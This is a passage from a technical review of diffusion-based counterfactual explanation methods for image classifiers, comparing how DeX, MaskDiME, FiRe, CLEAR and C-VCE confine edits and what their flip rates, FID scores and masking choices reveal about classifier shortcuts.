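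A control experiment for DeX added 200 random vectors to each embedding and recorded whether any of them changed the label. At least one did so with a confidence of 0.7 or more for 3% of the images in one collection and 26% in the other. DeX filters out low-confidence changes, but in the second collection even a fairly confident change is only moderate evidence that the removed concept matters.

DeX can also miss an attribute that may matter to the classifier. For a photograph of six people around a table, the description mentioned the people, but the tags included only items such as the table, chairs, cups and backpacks. In another photograph, three women were tagged as "wedding dresses, green dress". Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the classifier labels an image private simply because it contains people. DeX could not test this for either photograph because "people" was not among the tags.

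### MaskDiME: the classifier's gradient as a map

Methods without text avoid this dependence on a list, but they need another way to keep an edit small. DiME, an earlier diffusion method, lets the classifier's gradient affect the whole picture. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) extends DiME by using the size of the gradient to select which parts of the picture may change.

MaskDiME adds noise to a photograph and removes it in 60 steps. At each step, it quickly estimates the clean image and computes the target classifier's gradient for each pixel. The pixels with the largest gradients form a mask, which covers 5% of the image for smiles and 10% for the other tasks before MaskDiME expands it slightly. The gradient guides the denoising inside the mask, and MaskDiME fills the rest of the image with the original photograph plus the appropriate amount of noise. A second, smaller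 mask limits which changes appear in the clean estimate that the classifier receives at the next step.

The masks change from step to step, so the editable area can follow a mouth as it opens. Guo and colleagues tested the parts of the method on smiles in celebrity portraits:

| Version | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quick estimate, no mask | 95.8 | 55.2% |
| Same, with guidance eight times as strong | 15.9 | 100% |
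| Fixed mask | 4.2 | 99.7% |
| Changing masks | 0.7 | 100% |

Some of the improvement in FID would come from any mask, because masks preserve original pixels. Comparing the fixed and changing masks is more informative, although the areas they covered may also have differed. In a speed test on the same kind of portrait, MaskDiME was more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

Guo and colleagues warn that the masks may be inaccurate on ImageNet, where the classifier's gradients are noisy. They also note that there are no correct counterfactual images to compare the results with. The edits change the label 99.7% or 100% of the time on their three pairs of ImageNet classes, but this doesn't show that the masks cover everything the classifier uses.

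### FiRe: repeated edits at one noise level

Most of the same group developed FiRe, which they released in August 2026. A diffusion edit normally starts with a lot of noise, when large changes are possible but hard to confine, and ends with little noise, when only small details can change. FiRe stays at one intermediate level instead. It mixes the photograph $x_F$ with noise $\epsilon$ as

$$z = 0.6\,x_F + 0.4\,\epsilon$$

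and repeatedly adjusts $z$. After each adjustment, a generator called Pixel Mean Flow predicts the clean image in a single step, and the target classifier evaluates it. The edit stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85, or after 15 updates.

The strength of the guidance depends on how far the edit still has to go. For every update $k$ after the first, it is proportional to

$$\frac{k}{14}\cdot\frac{0.85-p}{0.85},$$

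where $p$ is the current probability of the target class. At $k=7$, a probability of 0.50 gives 21% of the base strength and a probability of 0.80 gives only 3%. In LDCE, by contrast, the classifier's push keeps its full length even after the label has changed. FiRe's approach seems better suited to an explanation, because changes made after the classifier has already switched labels are unnecessary.

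An ablation supports this. When Zeng and colleagues turned off early stopping on the smile task, the flip rate stayed at 99.9%, but the average number of facial attributes that changed rose from 1.22 to 1.42. With the same generator, 15 updates and no masks, the fixed noise level gave a flip rate of 95.2%, compared with 90.3% for the usual sequence of falling noise levels.

FiRe's full version flipped 99.9% of the smile and age labels on CelebA HQ. It also removed pacemakers from chest X-rays with a flip rate of 100%. The researchers chose the pacemaker in advance, so this result shows that FiRe can edit such a feature, but not that it would reveal one nobody suspected.

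In a test on 1,000 smaller portraits, FiRe took 6.4 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time. However, Zeng and colleagues had to train a new generator for each dataset, whereas MaskDiME reuses existing ones. For these portraits, training took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 images, so it would have to make almost 100,000 counterfactual images before the time saved equaled the training time.

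### CLEAR: removing only the part that conflicts

CLEAR, from October 2026, edits a compressed latent, as LDCE does. Its generator uses flow matching, which learns a velocity $v$ that moves a noisy latent towards a realistic image. The target classifier supplies a second direction $u$, which raises the target class's score. When the two directions conflict, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ along the velocity and a part $u_\perp$ perpendicular to it. It then weakens only the first part:

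$$\hat u = u_\perp + (1-\beta)\,u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right).$$

For example, let $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (-0.30, 0.95)$. Their cosine is −0.30, so $\beta$ is 0.6 and the result is $(-0.12, 0.95)$. CLEAR removes the opposing part completely if the cosine is −0.5 or lower, and leaves $u$ unchanged if the two directions don't conflict.

LDCE's filter is much stricter than CLEAR's, because it usually discards a perpendicular gradient that CLEAR would keep. LDCE also compares the gradient with a direction towards "a photo of a golf ball", whereas CLEAR compares it with a velocity that points towards realistic images in general. If a classifier associates golf balls with mown grass, CLEAR has no text model that could filter out the grass as not part of what the phrase describes.

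In practice, CLEAR changes the classifier's guidance only slightly. Zeng and colleagues report that it kept 83% to 89% of the conflicting part across five tasks, which corresponds to a typical cosine of only about −0.06 to −0.08. The adjustment still made a difference on smiles, where keeping the whole conflicting part raised the FID from 2.2 to 4.5 and removing all of it lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%.

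The complete method flipped at least 99.6% of the labels on two portrait tasks and three pairs of ImageNet classes. In a speed test on portraits of 256 by 256 pixels, it was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. FiRe's threefold speed-up was measured with different image and batch sizes, so the two figures don't show which method is faster.

### One connected region

FiRe and CLEAR both restrict the edit to a part of the image that matters to the classifier. They select the most important pixels, keep the largest connected group and expand it slightly. At the end, they restore the original photograph outside this region. Zeng and colleagues note in the CLEAR paper that this guarantees the background is unchanged, but doesn't guarantee that the region contains the right features.

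Keeping only the largest group of important pixels could hide a shortcut. Suppose a smile classifier responds to both the mouth and a copyright tag in the corner. The most important pixels would form two separate groups, and if the mouth's group were larger, the tag would stay unchanged. The finished image would have a new smile and receive a different label, with no sign that the tag also mattered. FiRe keeps earlier regions in its noisy image, but the visible changes still come from the latest connected region. MaskDiME keeps all the highest-gradient pixels, so it could change both places.

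Restricting edits to a chosen region can also make the evidence clearer. Sobieski and colleagues argue that unrestricted edits invite confirmation bias, because a viewer who sees many changes tends to credit the expected one. RCSB also lets a user draw the editable region by hand. To test the mown grass, the user would mark the grass and leave out the ball. If the label still changed to "golf ball", changing the grass alone would have been enough. The user doesn't need a word for the feature but has to suspect the grass first, just as it has to be on the list for DiffEx.

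### Conditioning beyond the target classifier

None of the three text-free methods tells its generator what the target class is while making an edit. Their generators differ in how they were trained, however:

| Method | Generator | Text | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME | Existing unconditional diffusion models | None | None |
| FiRe | One new unconditional model per dataset | None | None |
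| CLEAR, portraits | Existing unconditional flow model | None | None |
| CLEAR, ImageNet | Existing class-conditional flow model | None | In training, but not during editing |

CLEAR's ImageNet generator was trained with class labels, although it receives none when it edits a photograph. Those labels may have helped it learn how a zebra differs from a horse, but only the target classifier guides an edit towards "zebra".

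The FiRe paper by Zeng and colleagues explains that LDCE, TIME and PRISM are not directly comparable baselines because they rely on conditioning or supervision beyond the target classifier. Its CelebA HQ table nevertheless includes LDCE-txt and TIME. Both this table and the one in the CLEAR paper use the older preprint scores for LDCE-txt.

The reason for the exclusion is sound if the aim is to compare how well methods use a classifier's gradient. A prompt gives the generator information about the target class that FiRe's generator doesn't get, so a high flip rate could come partly from the prompt. But FiRe has its own advantage, because its generator was trained on the same portrait collection that provides the real images for FID, while LDCE-txt used a general model not trained specifically on these portraits. FiRe too relies on more than the target classifier, since its loss includes a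 perceptual term that compares images using another network's features.

A text-free counterfactual can still contain features that don't come from the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras only by their stripes. Its gradient adds stripes to a horse, and the generator, trained on many images of striped animals with short upright manes, changes the mane to match. A small mask would limit such changes, but not if the mane lies inside the editable region. Running the method with a randomised classifier, as discussed for DVCE, would help to measure them.

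*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a generator's learned associations can limit its edits. Its model, C-VCE, uses no text. It learns a set of labelled concepts, such as "smiling" and "beard", inside the denoising network, and a user requests an edit by switching a concept on or off. In a test of adding beards to women's faces, C-VCE changed only 1.3% of the labels, compared with 74.8% for a latent version of DVCE. Women with beards are rare in the training portraits, so C-VCE mostly left the faces unchanged.

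Oueslati and colleagues see this as a strength, because the older method's beards looked pasted on. It is also a serious limitation for explaining a classifier, because a user may want to know whether the classifier can recognise a beard on a woman, and an unchanged face doesn't show that. C-VCE differs from FiRe in using concept labels, but an unconditional generator trained on the same portraits would also have had very few examples of bearded women. It might fail to add the beard too, or change other parts of the face to make the beard more plausible.

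The generator must also cover the classifier's domain. FiRe needed a separate model for X-rays, and MaskDiME and CLEAR can only explain a classifier if a suitable generator exists or someone trains one. Training one for an orchid classifier would require many photographs of orchids, though they wouldn't need labels. LDCE-txt could start with the species names, as long as Stable Diffusion can generate the right flowers from them.

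When the generator is trained on the classifier's own photographs, an explanation can change features that nobody has named, which is hard to do with a prompt. If copyright tags appear in those photographs, the generator learns to draw them, and the classifier's gradient can then add or remove one. But if the tags appear almost only on smiling faces, the generator may add one along with a smile even when the tag doesn't affect the classifier's output.
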